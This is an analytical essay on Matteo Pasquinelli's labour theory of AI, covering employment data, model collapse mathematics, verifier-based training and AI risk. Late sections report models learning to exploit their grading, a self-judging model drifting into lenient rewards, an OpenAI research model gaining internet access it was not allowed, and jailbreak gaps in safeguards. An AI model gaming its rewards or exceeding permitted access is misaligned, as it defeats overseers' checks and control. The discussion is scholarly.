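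The French evidence is similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively was similar to that at other firms.

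Canadian data complicate the claim that AI has reduced youth hiring. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study that compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily take over. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

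None of these figures compares managers with the people they manage. Insofar as they are relevant to Pasquinelli's order of replacement, they count against it, because the American gap is among beginners, with no comparable gap among experienced workers. He could answer that an algorithm can take over a manager's function without the manager losing a job, and that payroll records miss most gig workers. Both points are fair, but they make "the master first" harder to test.

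One American finding fits the labour theory better than any evidence about jobs that Pasquinelli cites. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had declined in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment had grown where the work depends on knowledge gained through practice. Somebody has already put codified work into a form that others can follow, which is roughly what Smith and Babbage thought came before the machine, though such work isn't always simple or divided.

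### Kohlbry's review and Pasquinelli's reply

In *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, published in the journal *Critical Inquiry*, Kohlbry (2024) doubts that the book delivers the history it promises. Pasquinelli criticises histories "from above" in the introduction, but Kohlbry finds mostly intellectual history, with Babbage, Marx, John von Neumann and Hayek as the main characters. He says the method isn't designed to raise the voices of the people these machines have impoverished. His more damaging criticism is that the second half of the book turns to cybernetics and neural networks, where he expected to learn which factories or offices served as patterns for modern AI. He also finds that the chapter on the perceptron doesn't show concretely how social relations drove the technology. He praises the book for putting the abstractions behind AI in a new context, and hopes it will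 encourage more detailed studies of exploitation.

In *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies* (2024), Pasquinelli calls this a "political reversal" of his aims. He says he wrote a socio-technical history of how labour and technology share knowledge, and never set out to do ethnography. He attributes the misreading to a quarrel between two schools of Marxist theory.

Labour-form theories explain machines by how people organise work, while value-form theories start from commodities and money. People in a market exchange very different things as amounts of the same value, and some theorists think this abstraction has also shaped thought and technology. The philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel, for example, linked the abstract concepts of Greek philosophy to the first coins. Pasquinelli accepts that money may influence thinking, but calls it a "shallow inference" to say that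 thinking has the structure of money. He still wants to keep value in the analysis, and points out that the Babbage principle already combines the two approaches, since it is a way of both organising and pricing work.

Pasquinelli applies the same standard to his own side. In the 1930s Franz Borkenau argued that the mechanical thinking of the scientific revolution came directly from the division of labour, and Henryk Grossmann objected that Borkenau had left out the technology that connects the two. Pasquinelli sides with Grossmann, saying that reasoning by analogy is normal when starting a hypothesis but that a thesis shouldn't depend on it.

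Pasquinelli is right that an intellectual historian doesn't have to interview workers, but he hardly answers Kohlbry's complaint about the missing causal steps. He uses part of a short reply to discuss Kohlbry's theoretical loyalties and to point out that Kate Crawford, whom Kohlbry cites as a model, works for Microsoft Research. Pasquinelli and Joler had used Crawford's findings about ImageNet in 2020. As with Musk in the 2016 essay, Kohlbry's and Crawford's possible motives don't make what they say false.

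### A cause or a likeness?

The Difference Engine passes Pasquinelli's test fairly well. De Prony took the idea of dividing labour from Smith, and Babbage took the procedure from de Prony and explained in print how dividing work can lead people to invent machines. But the division of labour wasn't strictly necessary for conceiving such a machine, because the German engineer J. H. Müller had described one in 1786, before de Prony began his tables.

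The evidence for this chain is much thinner for large models. Pasquinelli tells Caffoni that the book is a "pre-history" that stops in the 1960s, although its conclusion describes large models as "homologous" to industrial machines. He promises more in the lecture, where he defines a theory of automation as a "causal model" of why automation takes one form rather than another. But when he turns to AI, he finds a "structural isomorphism" between labour, automation and the commodity. Seventeen months earlier, he had criticised other theorists' use of isomorphism.

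The causal part of his claim is easy to defend. People wrote the texts and labelled the pictures, and a language model without training text would produce gibberish. Employers' interest in saving wages also affects what companies build. The claim is weaker when applied to the design of the models. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017, mainly to improve translation and speed up training. Biologists now use transformers to model proteins, which evolved independently of human work. If one design suits both office email and proteins, the way a society divides its work probably didn't determine it. AI agents that assign tasks to other agents are a more promising example for Pasquinelli, because developers often make them resemble an office on purpose.

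The labour theory is a causal account of the Difference Engine and of the data large models learn from, but it remains an analogy when applied to how engineers designed those models.

The media theorist Gary Hall makes a different objection to the theory in *30-Second Book Review No.3* (2024). He writes the review as a mock prompt asking an AI for a book that will "foreclose the question of the politics of artificial intelligence in advance" by relying on a nineteenth-century labour theory. Hall would rather leave open the possibility that machine intelligence changes what people mean by politics and labour. His few lines of parody don't amount to an argument, and an old theory may be a good one. Pasquinelli also leaves more open than Hall allows, because he thinks a different society could build different machines. But Hall has noticed a real problem, because if every machine is by definition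 a product of social relations, no discovery about AI could prove Pasquinelli wrong.

### Four forms and the price of a token

In the 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli admits that the book concentrated on labour, and he widens the theory to combine four kinds of explanation, each with its own "form" in AI.

| Kind of theory | What explains automation | Form in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standpoint | Conflict between social groups | Microwork |
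| Labour | The division of work | Social patterns |
| Metric | The measurement of work | Psychometrics |
| Value | The pursuit of profit | "Eigencapital" |

Microwork means small online tasks done for small payments, such as labelling pictures on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. Jeff Bezos called the people who do it "artificial artificial intelligence", because they do what the software can't. Social patterns are the habits and movements that AI companies extract from data about people. According to the metric theory, instruments for measuring work turn into machines that do work. Pasquinelli's older example is the clock, which timed factory labour before Babbage used clockwork to calculate.

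The lecture's main new idea is that tokens are units of labour. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Pasquinelli treats it as the unit of cost for the small tasks that AI automates. He adds that workers must now buy tokens to work at all, and so pay to automate part of their own jobs.

But a token measures the length of a text, so the last word of a proof costs the same as the last word of a limerick. Pasquinelli calls the accumulation of tokens a "sort of Babbage principle expanded to a planetary scale". Model prices are a closer parallel to Babbage's principle. Companies charge more per token for their stronger models, so a customer can divide a job among models as the worked example divides it among workers, sending the hard two-tenths to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one.

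"Eigencapital" is less convincing. The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy use the word for a list of numbers that sums up a person's standing across many classifications, such as credit scores. Pasquinelli uses it for the capital of AI companies, and defines it as the ratio between a model's parameters and the size of its training data. He takes this ratio as an index of how far living knowledge has become machine knowledge. But a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens has the same ratio, 1 to 100, as a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. The second was trained on a hundred times as much text, so the ratio doesn't measure the amount of human knowledge in the machine.

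### Changing society before the machines

In the book's conclusion, Pasquinelli writes that the first step towards solving the problems he describes "is not technological but political". He means transforming, or in some cases abolishing, the organisation of labour on which the machines depend, including the wage system and property rights. He mentions proposals to turn the big platforms into public services or to build public alternatives. He also wants people to take AI systems apart "dataset by dataset" to see what they consist of. One of his examples is Turkopticon, a site that Lilly Irani helped create so that Mechanical Turk workers could make their side of the job visible.

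Pasquinelli calls hard-coding ethical rules into AI "highly insufficient and incomplete", because the rules don't address the political effects of automation. He has a point, since a delivery platform could follow every rule against lying and causing injury while its software still set the riders' pay and pace.

His order of steps is harder to accept. Abolishing the wage system would take decades at best, and more than a billion people already use AI. A cooperative that took over the delivery platform could raise the riders' pay at once, but it would also inherit the software and any faults in it.

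## Autonomy, AGI and AI risk, 2025–2026

In his Deutscher lecture of November 2025, Pasquinelli gives his most specific reason for thinking that AI can't become independent of society. He argues that automation of any kind is "never autonomous" because it has to keep up with what people do. Machines capture one way of working, people then change how they work, often by resisting the machines, and designers must adapt the machines again. He builds on the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel, who thought technological revolutions grew out of employers' attempts to break workers' resistance.

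For AI he adds a technical mechanism. People publish AI-written text on the web, companies collect it to train their next models, and those models get worse. Researchers call this model collapse. Pasquinelli concludes that AI needs a constant supply of fresh human data, both to avoid the decline and to follow changes in society, and so depends on "living labour". He expects companies to hunt for sources that AI hasn't contaminated, and treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the line between clean and possibly corrupted culture. (He also offers model collapse as a metaphor for a crisis of the global trade system, which no statistics about language models could confirm or refute.)

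### How models lose information

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, whom Pasquinelli cites, found that rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human text, and each new model learns from 1,000 words that the previous model wrote. The chance that the word doesn't occur in a given sample is

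(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37.

If a word with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 doesn't occur in the sample used to train the next model, that model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. If the word does occur, it runs a similar risk in the next round. After enough rounds, a single word fills all the text, and the chance that it is this word is only 1 in 1,000. This happens even if every model copies the frequencies in its sample perfectly. Real networks also make errors because of their limited size and imperfect training, which can speed up the process or slow it down.

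Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, small for its time. They trained it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The later models still learnt part of the task but predicted real text less well. Given a prompt about medieval English church towers, one early model in the chain generated text about a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. But when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly. This result is a problem for Pasquinelli's argument because the 10% was old data.

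### Adding to the old data

Companies don't usually throw their old data away, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two procedures, one that replaces the data in each round and one that adds the new synthetic data to everything collected before.

The difference is easiest to see with a model that estimates a single number, such as the average height in a country. The first model measures a sample of people, and its estimate is off by a random error e₁. It then makes up a second sample of the same size around its own estimate. A second model that sees only the made-up sample inherits e₁ and adds an error e₂ of its own. After n models, the estimate is off by

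e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

If each model instead averages all the samples so far, the second sample is only half of the data, the third is a third, and so on. The new errors shrink accordingly, and the total is

e₁ + e₂/2 + … + eₙ/n.

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. Let C be the expected squared error of the first model. Replacing the data gives nC, which grows without limit. Adding to the data gives

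C(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ C × π²/6 ≈ 1.64C.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove this bound for linear regression, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of d inputs. In that case C = σ²d/(T − d − 1), where T is the number of data points in each round and σ² is the variance of their random noise. They also consider a third procedure, which discards the human data but makes the synthetic set larger each round. Its error in the height example is C(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

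| Models in the chain | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger synthetic sets | Add to the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of C. The last two columns use the same amount of data, but the error stays bounded only if that data still includes the original sample.

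Experiments mostly agreed with the mathematics. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained chains of small language models on children's stories, and adding new data to the old kept the error stable or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, which counts against the view that only human text will do. With pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses vanished. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also reports that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. So keeping the old data prevents collapse, but it doesn't by itself make models better.

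Still, the result separates the need for past human work from the need for new human work, which Pasquinelli treats as the same. In Marx's terms, an archive of books and websites is dead labour, or work already done. The mathematics requires models to keep this archive but doesn't require anyone to go on writing, though *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists regular additions of new human data as another remedy.

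Pasquinelli also argues that models need fresh data because society changes, and this objection doesn't refute that. A model can't learn who won last week's election from an archive. But needing information about people is a weak form of dependence, and it gives them no control over the system.

### Training with a checker

Training by checkable rewards, where a program verifies a model's answers, weakens the argument further. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of 100 attempts. Training on all 100 would teach it nothing new, but it can learn from the one that passes the check. The model wrote that attempt, and the checker added the information that it was right.

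*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes the same distinction. Models that mostly recycle their own output lose variety and reinforce their errors, while training against hard, verifiable signals works. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), checked synthetic data can greatly outperform unchecked data, and in some settings it has beaten the full human-written dataset. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that only living labour keeps models from decaying.

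Some of the method's limits favour Pasquinelli. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) points out that many important kinds of training have no reliable reward, since any single score for open-ended writing or picture quality is bound to be subjective. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how a model that judges its own work instead can drift into approving nearly everything, because it has the same blind spots as a judge and because leniency raises its rewards just as better work does. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* treats model collapse and unreliable self-assessment as separate obstacles to self-improving AI.

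The dependence argument is strongest for essays, jokes and legal judgement, where people still have to judge what is good. It is much weaker for mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can do this instead. People built those checkers, but they have already done that work.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) warns that checking does more to "relocate" collapse than to abolish it, because in the long run the model imitates the checker, including its mistakes. If a checking program accepts a wrong answer, training will reward wrong answers of that kind. This problem is also central to the debate about AI risk.

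### Are language models getting worse?

Pasquinelli said in the lecture that language models were "increasingly struggling to generate consistent outputs" because of model collapse. He offered no measurements of current models, and the following year's results contradicted his claim.

METR, an independent AI evaluator, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. In its November 2026 report, "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", METR put this figure at up to 27 hours for public models on hard tasks with checkable answers. It had been about one hour in March 2025. A model that struggled to stay consistent could hardly finish work of that length, since one early mistake can ruin the rest.

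The AI company Anthropic provided a different kind of evidence in October 2026, in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT". 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each offering three ways to satisfy it, can all hold at once. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An internal Anthropic model found the core of a faster method without human input. The method can't have come from the archive, because the archive didn't contain it. (OpenAI refuted the same assumption that month.)

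Neither result measures how varied AI-written prose is, and Pasquinelli may well be right that AI makes public language more uniform. AI Forensics' *Critique of AI* (2026), the announcement of a Berlin panel he joined that February, lists the flattening of language among AI's harms. But uniform prose is a different complaint from inconsistent output, and AI's abilities can grow rapidly even if its prose is uniform.

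Both results concern operational autonomy and have almost no bearing on whether AI is independent of society. The model that found the 3-SAT method had learnt mathematics from centuries of human work. Pasquinelli can accept everything METR and Anthropic reported and still say, correctly, that AI depends on society today, but he can't use model collapse to show that it always will.

### Pasquinelli on AI risk

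Pasquinelli seems never to have discussed alignment research at length. In the lecture he mentions AGI only in passing, as a promise of full automation and human emancipation that he thinks AI's actual economic order contradicts. His interviews between 2024 and 2026 show that he worries instead about monopolies and work. In the headline of El Salto's *El problema de la IA no tiene que ver con la inteligencia* (2024), he says that the problem with AI has to do with monopolies, not intelligence. In a podcast his publisher Verso released that November, he discussed why AI would make people work more rather than less.

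Pasquinelli made his most direct remarks on safety in the interview with Anderson. He expected AI to do some good in medicine and other fields, "but only under strict human supervision". When Anderson asked about tricks that get chatbots to ignore their safeguards, Pasquinelli said a model's multidimensional space has gaps that its makers have left unprotected and that a user with a sense of humour can find. Alignment researchers would agree, and such gaps are one of their worries. Pasquinelli also thought it would be interesting to see how computer scientists pass their values on to machines, but said he was more interested in how culture and labour shape AI.

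Pasquinelli explained people's fear of AI by comparing it to the fear of the audience that supposedly ran from the Lumière brothers' film of an approaching train. People learnt to read moving images, and he expects them to learn to read AI in the same way. This is plausible for deepfakes, one of his examples. The comparison works less well for AI agents, which can do actual damage, such as deleting files, while the filmed train couldn't hurt anyone.

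Pasquinelli would probably regard alignment as a technical answer to a political problem, given these remarks and his view that ethical rules leave the politics of automation untouched. He would probably also see the fear of an AI takeover as another case of the projection he described in 2016. But this is an inference, and he might answer differently if presented with the current arguments.

Those arguments require only a system that is good at getting results and pursues the wrong ones, whether or not it resembles a brain or has feelings. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in "'Sock puppets'". Christiano worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are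 learning to exploit their grading. This is the checker problem from *Grounded Scaling* on a larger scale. Checkable rewards help models escape collapse, but they also encourage models to satisfy the checker rather than the user.

Christiano's three-year figure is open to doubt, because there are many steps between cheating on tests and taking over a society. Pasquinelli's critique doesn't address any of those steps, and a model could learn to cheat whether its design came from neurons, IQ tests or the division of labour.

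An incident at OpenAI that autumn shows that a model can depend completely on its developer and still get access it wasn't supposed to have. "Managing frontier AI risk", published by the company that November, describes how it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Pasquinelli could make the true and important point that staff were able to stop the work and that the model couldn't continue without them. But the model's dependence hadn't prevented the access, so OpenAI had to build separate controls. It now runs its frontier training without a live internet connection and has a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

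### A Marxist case for AGI

Other writers on the left accept much of Pasquinelli's history without sharing his scepticism about where AI is heading. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* (2024) cites *The Eye of the Master* for the history of AI and describes the technology as the product of millions of people's labour. It also criticises "AI debunkers", who dismiss AI as hype or keep redefining intelligence so that no machine has it.

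In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Nicolas Villarreal (2026) argues that current AI development is on track for AGI, "with all the associated risks", and that AGI will bring a new phase of class struggle and a new economic logic. He grants that there is an investment bubble and that nobody should take AI companies entirely at their word. But he thinks much of the left has stopped looking at the evidence. His main examples are AI systems that solved long-open mathematical problems and hacked real computer systems. He concedes that these systems mostly combined known techniques, but replies that machines couldn't do these things a year earlier.

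Villarreal borrows the phrase "remainder humanism" from the critic Leif Weatherby for the habit of defining as human whatever machines can't do yet, which shrinks with every new machine. He equates intelligence with learning and using language, and concludes that language models lead directly to AGI. This is the most doubtful part of his case, because people with severe language loss after a stroke can often still play chess or do sums. But the growing list of tasks that machines can do supports his forecast whatever intelligence turns out to be.

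He expects "artificial universal machines", able to do any kind of work, by 2040, a forecast he first made in *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (2023). The date now looks cautious. METR found that the length of the tasks AI models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 27 hours to a 2,000-hour working year in under two years. The trend may not last, and the figure covers only certain kinds of task, but 2040 leaves plenty of room for delay.

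Pasquinelli uses almost the same term in a passage of his book that he repeats in the lecture, calling large models a new kind of "Universal Machine" because they can imitate labour and collective behaviour in general. If he means this literally, his description is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is also about work. In that case, he and Villarreal disagree less about what the machines are than about whether their imitation can become good enough to replace the people they imitate.

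### If labour stops being needed

Pasquinelli's politics depend on whether AI will always need living labour. Workers have power over employers because employers need them, so if AI always needs their labour, they will always have something to withhold. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in "Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025), start from a similar idea but expect the opposite outcome. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, they expect institutions to have less reason to look after people, and people to have less power to make them. This could happen without a sudden loss of control over an AI or an AI planning a takeover.

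Oil states give some idea of how this could work. A government that relies on oil revenue can ignore its citizens more easily than one that relies on their taxes.

Pasquinelli quotes Mandel's view that capitalism meets its absolute limit when automation eliminates living labour, because there is then no more surplus value. In the formula Pasquinelli uses for the rate of profit, both v and s fall to zero. Mandel saw this as a crisis for capital, but Kulveit and colleagues show why it could be a crisis for everyone else. The owners of fully automated factories might earn no profit in Marx's sense and still have all the goods they wanted, without needing anyone's labour.

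Workers could also lose their power long before AI became independent of society. If 50 technicians maintained the robots that had replaced 1,000 dockers at a port, the port would still depend on living labour, as Pasquinelli says. The technicians could stop it by striking, but the dockers no longer could. "Never autonomous" may therefore be true of the port without helping most of its former workers.

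Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will become a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly every role. Employment figures don't show this yet, so for now Pasquinelli's account fits the labour market better. But his theory gives him a strong reason to worry about their forecast, because his politics rest on the power of workers, who would lose it if society no longer needed their labour.
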